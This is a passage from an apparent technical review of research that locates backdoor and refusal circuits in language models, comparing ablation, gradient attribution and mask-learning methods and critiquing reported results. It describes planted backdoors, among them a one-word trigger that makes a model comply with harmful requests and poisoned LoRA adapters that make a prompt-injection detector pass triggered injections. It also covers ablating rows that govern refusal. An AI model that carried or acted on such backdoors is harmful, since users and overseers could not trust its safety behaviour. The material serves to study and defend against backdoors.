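If neuron scores are only estimates, they should be checked by removing the neurons. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) did this for seven selectors in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. Their unit is a row of a weight matrix, a generalised neuron that produces one output dimension. They ablated a row by setting its weights and any bias to zero, and they pooled the rows of every attention and MLP matrix into one ranking.

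Two of the selectors, random scores and magnitude (the average size of the weights in a row), were controls or close to it. MeanActivation and Wanda use activity on sample texts. MeanActivation averages the size of the row's output, and Wanda multiplies each weight by the typical size of the input it acts on. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) trace the model's output back to the rows, with LRP passing credit backwards from layer to layer. Consensus-2 combines the integrated gradients and LRP rankings.

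The first test used ordinary text and five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. A good selector should do little harm when one removes the rows it ranks lowest and great harm when one removes those it ranks highest. Eswar and colleagues measured harm by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is hesitating between. They also measured how closely a ranking based on eight sample texts agreed with one based on 128. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of the rows removed:

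| Selector | Rank agreement, 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without the highest-ranked rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| MeanActivation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 |
| Consensus-2 | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8,320,000 |

Wanda produced almost the same ranking every time, but the rows it ranked least important were indispensable. In two of the five models, its ranking was reversed. A selector can consistently measure the wrong thing, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that it has found the right units.

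Even the best result was a badly damaged model, with a perplexity of 66. Its average accuracy on eight standard tasks was 0.392, compared with about 0.28 for the failed selectors. LRP also has a problem in this model that the paper doesn't discuss. When Eswar and colleagues removed as many rows from each layer as LRP had chosen, but picked the rows at random, perplexity was 459, lower than the 830 for LRP's own choice. LRP may have identified which layers contain dispensable rows without identifying the rows themselves.

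In the second test, Eswar and colleagues scored rows in four instruction-tuned models by contrasting harmful requests with matched harmless ones, then measured whether zeroing the selected rows made the model refuse more often. The intact Llama-3.1-8B refused 2.4% to 48.8% of the harmful requests, depending on the topic. Zeroing the rows chosen by the three tracing selectors made it refuse 82% to 95% of the harmful requests about hate and crime. It refused at most 8% of the matched harmless requests, and perplexity rose by only 2 to 4.

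Random selection reached between 5% and 38% across the five topics. MeanActivation lowered refusal on all of them, including from 48.8% to 12.4% on hate. Wanda had the most stable ranking, but Eswar and colleagues did not test it on refusal. The paper's introduction therefore conflates two selectors when it says that the most rank-stable one also reduced refusal.

For refusal, the choice of rows mattered as well as the choice of layers. On every topic, the rows LRP selected raised refusal far more than random rows from the same layers. The gap was smallest on adult content (50% against 4%) and largest on medical requests (77% against 0.3%).

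Removing the rows substantially reduced the model's capabilities. For hate and crime, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 22 to 34 percentage points, and the refusal rate on a harder set of harmless requests rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Medical and legal requests required removing more rows, up to about a tenth of them, which could reduce GSM8K accuracy to zero. The reported refusal rates are the best of 36 settings and rely on a single classifier.

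Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is concentrated in the MLPs, but the concentration is mild. Their evidence is that 77.6% of LRP's top 1% of rows came from the gate and up matrices, which hold two thirds of all the rows in Llama-3.1-8B. More importantly, the top 1% chosen by LRP and the top 1% chosen by integrated gradients overlapped by only 3% to 6%, yet removing either set produced refusal. Scoring can therefore find a set of rows that works even when other sets would work too, and Eswar and colleagues don't claim that theirs is unique.

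### Heads by intervention, neurons by gradient

Given the compute each method needs, it seems sensible to patch the heads exactly, estimate the neurons' effects, and then find out how the heads and neurons fit together. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) built a circuit of both heads and neurons this way in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They studied how Pythia-1b, which has 128 heads and 131,072 MLP neurons, makes a verb agree with its subject in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are".

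1. They intervened on each head at the last position before the verb, both by setting it to its average and by swapping in its value from the sentence with the other subject number ("The key to the cabinet").
2. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by a gradient, using the rule that had worked best for Arora and colleagues. They treated the scores as suggestions and confirmed the leading neurons by intervention.
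3. To find the route, they changed a neuron and measured the effect on the verb. Then they changed it again while holding fixed what a given head copied from that position. Whatever part of the effect disappeared must have travelled through that head.

The final circuit has one head, in layer 13, and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and strengthen the signal that it is plural. The head carries the signal to the end of the sentence, where the other eight neurons influence the choice of verb, some of them toward the wrong one.

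Replacing all of the circuit's values with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing them with values from the other sentence produced 83% of the change that swapping the subject would have. The rest of the model was running in both tests, so neither shows that the circuit could work on its own. Most of the effect came from the head, which scored 67% and 68% when tested alone.

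The assembly took a good deal of judgement. Yao and colleagues added a few neurons by hand after an earlier analysis with another method, pruned 21 candidates to 18, and left out a second head that carries some of the signal. They say applying the approach to other tasks would require a more general procedure. They did not measure what else the model loses without these units. For a backdoor, that would matter as much as whether removing the units disables it.

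The head is probably the least precise part of the circuit. Its output has 256 dimensions, but Yao and colleagues found that a single direction accounted for the head's whole effect on agreement. Replacing the rest of the output with its average barely changed the choice of verb.

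## Learning a mask over heads and neurons together

Yao and colleagues assembled their circuit partly by hand, whereas mask learning selects the units by gradient descent. Every unit gets a switch, and training adjusts all the switches together to preserve the behaviour with as few units as possible. Yu and colleagues built SafeSeek, their method for locating backdoors and refusal, on this idea.

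### One switch per unit

SafeSeek gives each unit u a trainable number z_u, squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and multiplies the unit's output by the result:

m_u = sigmoid(z_u), new output = m_u · u(x).

A value of 1 leaves the unit alone, and a value of 0 ablates it with zero. The model's own weights stay fixed. In the general form of the method, training minimises

KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ Σ_u m_u.

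The first term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the full model's, and is zero when they are identical. The second term penalizes size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A unit is worth keeping if removing it would raise the first term by more than it would lower the second.

When a unit is fully on, the gradient with respect to its switch is the unit's output times the gradient with respect to that output. This is the attribution-patching score with zero as the replacement value. Mask learning therefore starts with the same rough estimate as the selectors that need the least compute, but it recomputes the estimate after every change to the mask.

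Recomputing the gradients helps when units can substitute for each other. If either of two neurons can supply a signal, both gradients start at zero. The size penalty pushes both switches down until one neuron is off. The other is then the only source of the signal, so its gradient is no longer zero and training keeps it on.

Yu and colleagues trained their masks on 100 examples for 100 passes. This took about half an hour, and each search ran on one A100 graphics processor.

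### Hard switches and the straight-through estimator

A switch that can take any value between 0 and 1 must be rounded to 0 or 1 before it defines a circuit, and rounding can remove a signal the model needs. Suppose two neurons supply the same signal and the model needs 0.8 of it. Training can set each switch to 0.4, since the penalty is the same as for 0.8 and 0. Rounding at 0.5 then turns off both neurons and removes the signal.

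SafeSeek therefore rounds during training:

m̂_u = 1 if m_u > 0.5, otherwise 0.

This creates a new difficulty. A step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient is zero and training cannot move z_u. The way round this is the straight-through estimator, which uses the hard value in the forward pass and pretends in the backward pass that no rounding took place. In one formula,

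m_u^ste = m_u + sg(m̂_u − m_u),

where sg ("stop gradient") marks a quantity that the backward pass treats as a constant. Going forward, m_u cancels and leaves the binary value m̂_u. Going backward, only the smooth m_u has a gradient.

For example, a unit with z_u = 0.2 has m_u = 0.55, so it is fully on. If a training step lowers z_u to −0.1, m_u becomes 0.475 and the unit is off in the next forward pass. z_u still gets a gradient, so a later step can turn the unit back on.

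In *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) credit the straight-through estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They studied networks whose neurons turn on or off at random, and they call the estimator clearly biased. Its gradient has the right sign in a single layer, but this is not guaranteed with more layers.

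A mask is easier in one respect, because its switches do not depend on the text and each gradient crosses only its own threshold. However, the gradient describes the effect of a small change in a switch that actually jumps from 1 to 0. If the model's response to the unit is strongly nonlinear, the training step can go in the wrong direction.

Bengio and colleagues also tried multiplying the gradient by the slope of the sigmoid, and got better results without the slope. SafeSeek's formulas include it, since the gradient has to pass through m_u to reach z_u. The slope is 0.25 at z_u = 0 and less than 0.007 at z_u = 5. Under plain gradient descent, z_u would barely change once it was far from its threshold, even if changes elsewhere had made its unit important again.

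Yu and colleagues tested the method without the estimator. For the backdoor in the Llama model, this produced the collapsed model described earlier, whose attack success rate and GSM8K accuracy were both 0.0%. Its responses to prompts with the trigger had no measurable word overlap with the reference answers (0.0%, compared with 52.7% for the full method). The collapsed mask removed 0.10% of units, compared with 0.42% for the working mask, so removing fewer units does not necessarily do less damage to the model.

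Without the estimator, the search for refusal units also failed, but less completely. The attack success rate reached 21.1% instead of 96.9%, and GSM8K accuracy was 41.9% instead of 67.6%.

Yu and colleagues blame the mismatch between soft training and hard testing. The starting values may also have contributed. Their main text describes switches that start close to 1, but the appendix gives a starting value of z_u = 0.2. With this value, hard switches still start fully on, but soft switches would run every unit in the model at 55% strength from the first step. If the comparison run used the same starting value, it began with a badly damaged model.

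The result applies to SafeSeek's own set-up. Other ways of training masks, including the two methods at the end of this section, work without the estimator.

### Two masks for one backdoor

The general formula preserves everything the full model does, so it can't separate a backdoor from the model's normal behavior. Yu and colleagues therefore train two masks at once, one defining a clean subgraph that should work normally and ignore the trigger, and the other defining a backdoor circuit that should produce the planted output on its own.

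Let T(x) be the prompt x with the trigger added, y the planted output, and ℓ a measure of how far a response is from a target. The loss for the clean subgraph is

ℓ(clean(x), full(x)) + ℓ(clean(T(x)), full(x)).

The clean subgraph should answer an ordinary prompt as the full model does, and should answer a triggered prompt as the full model answers the same prompt without the trigger. The loss for the backdoor circuit is

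ℓ(circuit(T(x)), y) − ℓ(circuit(x), full(x)).

The circuit should give the planted output when the trigger is present and depart from the model's usual answer when the trigger is absent. These requirements allow the planted output on ordinary prompts too. If the backdoor makes the model refuse, for example, refusing an ordinary prompt would also depart from the usual answer. The finished circuit nevertheless refused almost every prompt with the trigger and almost none without it. This is reasonable evidence that it responds to the trigger, although it might be producing gibberish on the ordinary prompts.

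The third part of the loss concerns size. Write c_u for the unit's switch in the clean subgraph and b_u for its switch in the backdoor circuit. In the search over generalised neurons, the penalty for each unit is

c_u b_u + 0.5 (1 − c_u) + 5 b_u.

| Unit is in | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Clean subgraph only | 0 |
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Backdoor circuit only | 5.5 |
| Both | 6 |

Ordinary units have no penalty. Removing a unit from the clean subgraph adds a penalty of 0.5, and including one in the backdoor circuit adds at least 5. The clean subgraph and the backdoor circuit need not be complements, so the number of units whose removal stops a backdoor can differ from the number of units that reproduce it.

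The overlap term is weak because removing a unit that belongs to both sets from the clean subgraph lowers its penalty only from 6 to 5.5. If the unit helps at all on ordinary prompts, the increase in clean loss from removing it can easily outweigh that reduction.

Even so, the overlap term may help with redundant backdoors. In the invented example with two routes (H1 to N1 and H2 to N2), switching off one unit changes nothing, so the triggered prompts produce no gradient for the clean subgraph. Its size penalty doesn't help either, because it favours keeping units on. The backdoor circuit, however, is pushed to shrink and may keep only H2 and N2. The overlap term then pushes those two out of the clean subgraph, leaving H1 to N1 as the only working route. The triggered prompts now produce a gradient that can break that route.

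In that example, H2 also copies digits for arithmetic. The clean loss would protect H2 only if some of the training prompts required copying digits. With 100 examples, many abilities will not appear in the prompts, so the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues ran afterwards are a necessary check on the mask.

### How much should a head cost?

A single penalty is enough when all the units are of one kind. A search over both heads and neurons requires deciding whether adding one head to a circuit should count as much as adding one neuron, ten or a hundred.

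Counting every unit equally penalises heads very little for their size. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head has about as many weights of its own as 85 MLP neurons. With a penalty of 1 per unit, keeping that many weights adds 1 to the total penalty if they belong to a head and 85 if they belong to neurons. If a behaviour could run through either one head or ten neurons, the search would keep the head, although the ten neurons have only about an eighth as many weights.

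Several other rules are possible. For Llama-3.1-8B they give very different rates:

| The penalty counts | One head costs as much as |
|---|---|
| Units | 1 neuron |
| Weights that belong to the unit alone | 85 neurons |
| Numbers the unit passes on at each token | 128 neurons |
| The unit's share of all units of its kind | 448 neurons |

None of these measures how much ability the model loses when the unit is removed, which is what a developer would most like to know. The loss on ordinary prompts measures this only for the abilities those prompts require.

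Yu and colleagues set the rates by hand. These are their values for the mixed searches:

| Search | Heads | Neurons | One head costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor: putting a unit in the backdoor circuit | 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.01 neurons |
| Backdoor: taking a unit out of the clean subgraph | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 neurons |
| Refusal | 3.0 | 0.5 | 6 neurons |

In the backdoor search, heads are the larger unit but have the smaller penalty, so the settings favour them even more than an equal penalty would. In the refusal search, heads have a larger penalty than neurons, though still far less than in proportion to their weights. The rate differs by a factor of 600 between the backdoor circuit and the refusal search. The last column assumes that the penalties are sums over units, as in the published formula. If the code instead averages them over each kind of unit, all three rates rise by the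 same factor, so the 600-fold difference remains.

The balance between heads and neurons in the results therefore depends partly on the penalty rates chosen for the search. Removing the backdoor took 1.37% of the heads and 0.59% of the neurons, but a different rate might have produced an equally good set with fewer heads and more neurons. The penalties aren't the only influence, since the refusal search removed a larger share of heads (3.03%) even though it penalized them more heavily. But Yu and colleagues report only one setting for each search, so we can't tell how much of the 1.37% is due to the backdoor and how much to the penalty rates.

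The searches restricted to one kind of unit also have their own settings. In the backdoor search over heads alone, Yu and colleagues dropped the loss on the backdoor circuit's output, because that circuit would consist only of heads and the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. So comparing searches over different units also means comparing different training objectives.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) avoids the exchange rate by using only small units. Each unit is one MLP neuron, one attention channel, or one dimension that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each carries a single number per token, and the size penalty counts them all equally. The training is otherwise much like SafeSeek's, with a hard threshold in the forward pass and a smooth substitute in the backward pass. The main difference is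 that a switched-off unit takes its average value over the training text instead of zero.

They applied the method to small language models that they had trained on Python code with most weights set to zero. The learned masks gave much smaller circuits than picking the units with the highest gradient scores. The circuit for choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string has 12 units and nine connections. The circuits from these models passed isolation tests, and ablating them severely damaged performance on the tasks.

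This does not carry over easily to a deployed model. Circuits in ordinary models were about 16 times larger for the same quality of prediction, and Gao and colleagues think models like theirs are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Finding a circuit made of channels also doesn't show which heads to remove, since the channels may be spread across many heads.

### Blocks, heads and neurons in one search

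*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) puts switches on large and small units at the same time. Every layer has one switch for the whole attention stage and one for the whole MLP. Within these, each head, each attention channel, each hidden value of the MLP and each dimension of the MLP's output has its own switch. GPT-2 small needs about 55,000 switches in total.

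The levels are nested, so the masks could contradict each other. For example, an MLP might be off while 500 of its neurons are marked as on. After training, Haider and colleagues therefore turn off all the children of any parent that is off.

Their method also differs from SafeSeek in what "off" means. They run the model on two prompts that differ in a detail the task depends on, such as "The war started in 1950 and ended in 19" and the same sentence with 1901. Each unit's output is then a mixture:

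h = m · h_clean + (1 − m) · h_corrupted.

With m = 1 the unit computes its output as usual, and with m = 0 it takes its value from the corrupted run. This is activation patching, except that m can also take values between 0 and 1.

Haider and colleagues chose corrupted values over zeros and averages to reduce a general risk in mask learning. A large network contains an enormous number of subnetworks, and some of them may perform a task differently from the intact model. Training a mask could find one of these instead of the model's own mechanism. They argue that corrupted values make this less likely because the units outside the circuit actively push towards the wrong answer.

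The objection applies to SafeSeek, which sets units to zero. It matters more for a backdoor circuit, which has to work with about 98% of the units at zero, than for the removal set, where almost all of the model is still running. A good control would be to run the same search on the model before it was poisoned, when it had no backdoor. If the search still produced a small circuit that gave the planted output, the circuit would be weak evidence about the backdoor. Yu and colleagues report backdoor searches only on poisoned models.

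Haider and colleagues use random switches to get values of exactly 0 and 1. At each step, they draw a value for every switch from a distribution that training can shift up or down, stretch the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, then set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. A switch in the middle of its range comes out as exactly 0 about 17% of the time, exactly 1 equally often, and somewhere in between the rest of the time. The penalty is the probability that the switch is not zero, and a unit is kept at the end if that probability is more than one half. Because units are sometimes fully off during training, the model is exposed to their absence, and the gradient doesn't need a straight-through estimator.

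The method was tested on three tasks in GPT-2 small: completing a sentence with the right name, choosing the pronoun that fits a name, and choosing a year later than the one given. Every component outside the circuit was set to the value it has on a corrupted input.

| Task | Heads kept, of 144 | Whole MLPs kept, of 12 | MLP hidden neurons removed | Divergence from full model (KL) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
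| Name | 34 | 6 | 73.6% | 0.466 | 95.8% |
| Pronoun | 32 | 3 | 91.1% | 0.337 | 98.4% |
| Later year | 9 | 6 | 90.9% | 0.048 | 99.2% |

The circuits get the answers right, but on two tasks they don't match the full model closely. An earlier method that learns masks over connections had divergences of 0.169 on the names task and 0.070 on the pronouns task. That method kept every MLP, so Haider and colleagues got smaller circuits partly by accepting a looser match.

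They report removing at least 59.8 percentage points more of the MLP neurons than earlier methods. This margin overstates the improvement because two of the three earlier methods only cut connections between whole heads and whole MLPs, so they could not remove individual neurons. The third also removes individual weights, but a neuron counts as removed only when all its connections are gone.

The memory savings are more useful. The search needed 6.3 gigabytes, compared with 17.6, 33.4 and 72.8 for the other three methods, although the last figure comes from loading the whole dataset as one batch. The search took just under six minutes, while the two other methods that learn masks each took more than 45 minutes and a gradient-based ranking took 21 seconds.

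Haider and colleagues replace SafeSeek's hand-set rates with a rule that scales the penalty at each level to run from 0 to 1. A single setting then controls all the levels, so they don't need to be tuned separately, but the rule still fixes how heavily a head is penalized relative to a neuron. If every level carries the same total penalty, then GPT-2 small divides one share among 144 heads and an equal share among 36,864 hidden neurons, so one head carries the same penalty as 256 neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, one head carries the same penalty as 448 neurons. Both ratios are higher than the ratio of weights in a head to weights in a neuron.

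Haider and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 heads, show how the levels can interfere with each other. For the later-year task, the search kept all 25 heads in each of four layers and no heads anywhere else. They conclude that the computation is highly localised. That may be right, but in GPT-2 small the same task needed only one to three heads in any layer. It seems at least as likely that the search removed whole attention stages and then never separated the useful heads from the useless ones in the four that were left. If so, the result identifies four layers but doesn't show which of their 100 heads matter.

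The method also runs on Llama-3.1-8B with a single 40-gigabyte processor. For the name task, it kept 92 of the 1,024 heads and about 94,000 MLP neurons, a fifth of all the neurons. That is a lot for choosing between two names, and a stronger penalty or a different rate might well have removed more.

Haider and colleagues note that their masks find units but not the connections between them. In the invented backdoor, a mask containing H1, H2, N1 and N2 would not show that H1 feeds N1 and H2 feeds N2, which someone would need to know to break both routes while keeping H2. A second search over the connections among the remaining units can provide some of this information. For the name task, it raised the share of connections removed from 93.4% to 97.1%, needed 1.3 gigabytes more memory, and lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 96.1%.

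They did not run removal tests or measure what else the model could still do without these units. Their sets are candidates for sufficient circuits, and it is still unknown whether the same kind of search would find a good removal set for a backdoor.

### A budget instead of a penalty

According to Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, mask learning needs a lot of manual tuning and is often unstable to train. They trace both problems to the size penalty and the tricks used to get gradients through hard switches, and their method uses neither.

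Each unit has a score s_u, which starts at zero. Every training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a budget k at random, between 1 and one less than the number of units.
2. Set each switch to sigmoid(s_u + c), choosing the shift c so that the switches add up to k.
3. Run the model with each unit's output mixed with its value on another prompt, as in Haider and colleagues' method.
4. Adjust the scores to improve the behaviour. There is no term for size.

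With scores of 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of 1, the switches are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, they are about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Because the budget keeps changing, training favors high scores for units that are useful even in a small circuit. The scores therefore give a ranking that one can cut at any size, whereas an ordinary mask needs a new training run for each size.

The switches are soft during training and hard in the tests. Yu and colleagues blamed this mismatch for their collapse, but it did no such harm here. On the leaderboard of MIB, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the version that ranks connections scored 5.6 on average, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry. Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out that this average favours large circuits, so they added a measure that gives small circuits more weight. Their method was sometimes slightly behind integrated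 gradients on the added measure. When they drew small budgets more often, it moved ahead, but its original score fell somewhat.

They also tried a mixed set of units, counting each MLP neuron and each attention head separately at every token. The method had the highest MIB-style score there too. But the budget counts a head and a neuron as one unit each, so it again weights them equally, although nobody chose that weighting. A head that contributes slightly more than a neuron will rank above it, no matter how much else the head does.

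For comparison, they trained two ordinary mask methods with many penalty strengths (λ). The masks were nearly nested, meaning that a stronger penalty mostly removed further units from the same set. This makes the choice of λ less of a concern, since λ seems mainly to set the cutoff in a fairly stable ranking of units. The rate between heads and neurons remains a concern, because changing it changes the ranking itself.

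## Where backdoors have been found: heads and MLPs

Most researchers who search a language model for a backdoor look only at attention heads or only at MLPs, and they have found backdoors in whichever they searched. Both sets of findings can be right if a backdoor needs both heads and MLPs, since removing either would then stop it. Whether this explains the results depends on what each experiment removed, which varies more than a reader would expect from the papers' headline claims.

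### Heads that bring on the backdoor

The most detailed case for heads comes from Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*. They planted three backdoors, one at a time, in each of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B:

- *Label change.* Lines of Shakespeare around a news article make the model file sports news as world news.
- *Fixed output.* A phrase about the current year at the start of a request makes the model refuse it, however harmless it is.
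- *Jailbreak.* A single word at a random position makes the model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

They planted all of these with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's own weights fixed and trains a small add-on for each weight matrix. The add-ons covered both attention and MLP matrices, so training could have put the backdoor in either.

They first checked that the trigger leaves a trace inside the model. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, using the residual stream at the last token. From the first layer on, the probes were right 90% to 100% of the time. Only attention moves information between positions, so heads must have carried information about an early trigger to the last token. But a probe can't show that the backdoor uses this information. A probe on a clean model might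 do just as well, since the two sets of prompts contain different words.

The next step was to score every head:

1. Average the head's output at the last token over many prompts with the trigger. Call the result ā.
2. Run the model on a prompt x without the trigger, but set the head's output to ā.
3. Measure how much more likely the planted response y becomes.
4. Average over many prompts.

For a response of n tokens, the score on one prompt is

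P(y | x, head set to ā)^(1/n) − P(y | x)^(1/n).

The n-th root turns the probability of the whole response into a typical probability per token. For example, a four-token response with probability 0.0016 counts as 0.2. Most heads scored close to zero. For the fixed-output backdoor in Llama, the highest-scoring head was in layer 30 of 32 and raised the probability per token by about 20%.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the backdoor depends on the top-scoring heads by setting them to zero on prompts with the trigger, since a high score does not show this. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

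| Model and backdoor | Intact | 8 heads removed | 16 heads removed | 32 heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, label change | 100.0 | 95.2 | 29.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama, fixed output | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama, jailbreak | 75.8 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen, label change | 91.9 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen, fixed output | 100.0 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 78.9 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 54.3 |

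According to their abstract, ablating about 3% of the heads reduces the attack success rate by over 90%. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version presented at ICML 2026, repeats this claim. The claim holds in two of the six cases, both in Llama. In Qwen, ablating 32 heads, about 4% of the total, reduced the attack success rate by two thirds at most and hardly weakened the fixed-output backdoor.

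They did not run a general benchmark after the ablation or compare these heads with randomly chosen ones, so the fall for the label-change backdoor could partly reflect general damage. Such damage is a less likely explanation for the jailbreak result, because any response without a refusal phrase, even gibberish, would have counted as a success. The 3.5% rate therefore means that nearly all the responses contained a refusal phrase. But the ablated model might also refuse harmless requests.

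### Switching the backdoor on without a trigger

The outputs of the same heads can also trigger the backdoor on clean prompts. Yu, Zhou and colleagues summed the average triggered outputs ā of the top 32 heads into a "backdoor vector" and added it to the residual stream at the last token of a clean prompt, at a single layer. This raised the attack success rate from zero to 48–85% for the three backdoors in Llama and 27–100% in Qwen, taking the best layer in each case. Vectors built from random heads never raised it above 7%.

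Subtracting the vector on triggered prompts usually suppressed the backdoor. Llama's fixed-output backdoor fired on 100% of triggered prompts before subtraction and 4.7% after, whereas ablating the same 32 heads had only lowered the rate to 69.5%. This is probably because other heads carry the same signal, which subtraction can cancel whichever head it came from. If so, this backdoor has a fairly simple signal, but ablating a small set of heads can't remove it.

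### Changing where heads look

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a gentler ablation. It makes a head spread its attention evenly over all the earlier tokens, so the head still copies information but no longer selects what to copy. The paper is mainly about a defence that plants extra, known backdoors in a suspect model and then trains all of them away together. It uses the ablation to study how the extra backdoors affect the original one.

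In a Qwen2.5-7B model, flattening a single head in a key layer cut the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2% for one of the triggers the researchers planted. For the original trigger, the reduction was 39.8% to 43.2% before they added their own backdoors and 72.4% to 99.2% afterwards. The key layer also moved from layer 18 to layer 4.

These effects are large for a single head, and the range, 39.8% to 43.2%, is oddly narrow. If one head in the layer carried the signal, ablating the others should do little, but every head mattered about equally. This may be partly because seven heads share each set of keys in this model, and Lin and colleagues describe scaling down both the queries and the keys. If they scaled the shared keys, flattening attention in one head would have flattened it in all seven.

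That can't explain a second result, from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model whose heads don't share keys. Its backdoor came from poisoning the data for reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for responses people prefer. Flattening a single head in layer 5 or layer 11 cut the attack success rate by 97%, averaged over the heads in that layer. It seems unlikely that each of a layer's 32 heads is separately essential to the backdoor. Perhaps the backdoor is fragile, and any disturbance in those layers breaks it. The experiment is better evidence for which layers are sensitive than for which heads matter.

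In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a trigger made the attention patterns of some heads in backdoored Llama 2 models almost identical. They compared pairs of heads using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions. The 99th percentile of these similarities rose from between 0.89 and 0.93 on clean prompts to between 0.97 and 0.995 on triggered ones. They attribute this to many heads focusing on the trigger because it is the easiest clue to the planted answer.

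They give each head a safety score,

S = 1 − [α × (highest similarity to another head) + (1 − α) × (gradient score)],

where the gradient score measures how strongly the loss depends on the head's output, scaled so that the largest value is 1. Heads with low S count as suspicious. The defence trains their attention patterns towards the average pattern of the safe heads, then fine-tunes the model on a few clean examples, with a much lower learning rate for the suspicious heads.

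For a backdoor in Llama 2 that triggers refusals, combining head realignment with fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate from 96.6% to 11.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.1%. Most of the reduction came from realigning the heads, which alone brought the rate to 18.5%, with accuracy at 83.5%. Fine-tuning alone left the rate at 50.3%. But realignment is itself a form of training and can affect more than the heads it targets, so it is weaker evidence of the backdoor's location than ablation would be.

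*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six strategies for pruning attention heads. None prunes MLP neurons, so the paper compares ways of choosing heads and offers limited evidence about where backdoors are located. It tests the strategies on BERT, an older and smaller text classifier, with the task of telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

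The pruning strategies don't use the trigger. Most remove the heads that matter least on clean text, in the hope that the backdoor is there, and then fine-tune the model on clean data. When the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, the model still misread 41.7% of negative reviews as positive after fine-tuning alone. The best pruning strategy lowered this to 31.7%, but fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning gave 33.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs. When the trigger was a writing style, the corresponding figures were 35.4%, 28.1% and 28.2%. Accuracy on clean text stayed above 90%. Heads that do little on clean text therefore don't seem to hold much of these backdoors.

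### From toy models to poisoned adapters

The first evidence for MLPs came from very small models. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) trained two models, each with three layers and 338,000 parameters, on strings of positive and negative words. A trigger word made the models switch from positive words to negative ones. Replacing the output of any one of the three MLPs with its average removed the switch completely. Replacing the second attention stage did not weaken it. The third attention stage mattered a good deal in one model but not in the other, and without the first, the output was incoherent.

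They also froze parts of the model while planting the backdoor. With the MLPs frozen, the model learned only a weak backdoor and took 50% longer. The backdoors were strongest when they froze nearly everything except the first MLP and the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words). They concluded that the backdoor needs the attention heads, but that the heads can keep their weights from the clean model.

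In GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, the contrast was weaker. Lamparth and Reuel used a classifier to estimate the probability that an output was toxic, which averaged 0.29 for triggered prompts. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered this average to between 0.13 and 0.19, while ablating the attention stage in any one of layers 2 to 8 left it between 0.23 and 0.29. Each ablation covered a whole stage, and an MLP in GPT-2 has twice as many weights as the attention stage in the same layer. The planted backdoor was also weak, and Lamparth and Reuel caution that their results may not carry over to better backdoors or larger models.

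Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studies what poisoning changes in the weights of LoRA adapters, small files of trained add-ons that people share online. The adapters turned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters into a detector of prompt injections, inputs that try to hijack an AI system. With a poisoned adapter, the detector labeled an injection as benign if it contained a citation of a technical standard. Twenty-five poisoned examples were enough for a 100% attack success rate, while clean accuracy stayed at about 95%.

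Lelle compared 30 poisoned adapters with four clean ones by the size of the add-on for each weight matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions. Poisoning increased the add-ons in the MLPs by 1.9% to 2.9% and those in attention by 0.4% to 1.4%. The differences are small but consistent. They don't show which matrices the backdoor depends on, so Lelle ran a patching experiment:

1. Run a clean adapter on 30 triggered inputs and store the outputs of one type of matrix.
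2. Run a poisoned adapter on the same inputs, but insert the stored outputs in four neighbouring layers.
3. Move the four-layer window through the model and record the attack success rate each time.

Without patching, the attack worked on 22 of the 30 inputs. Patching in the clean outputs of the MLPs' last matrix (W_down) in layers 18 to 21 reduced this to one. Doing the same for the gate matrix in layers 17 to 20 reduced it to three. For the matrix that produces the attention values, the best window of layers reduced it to 14.

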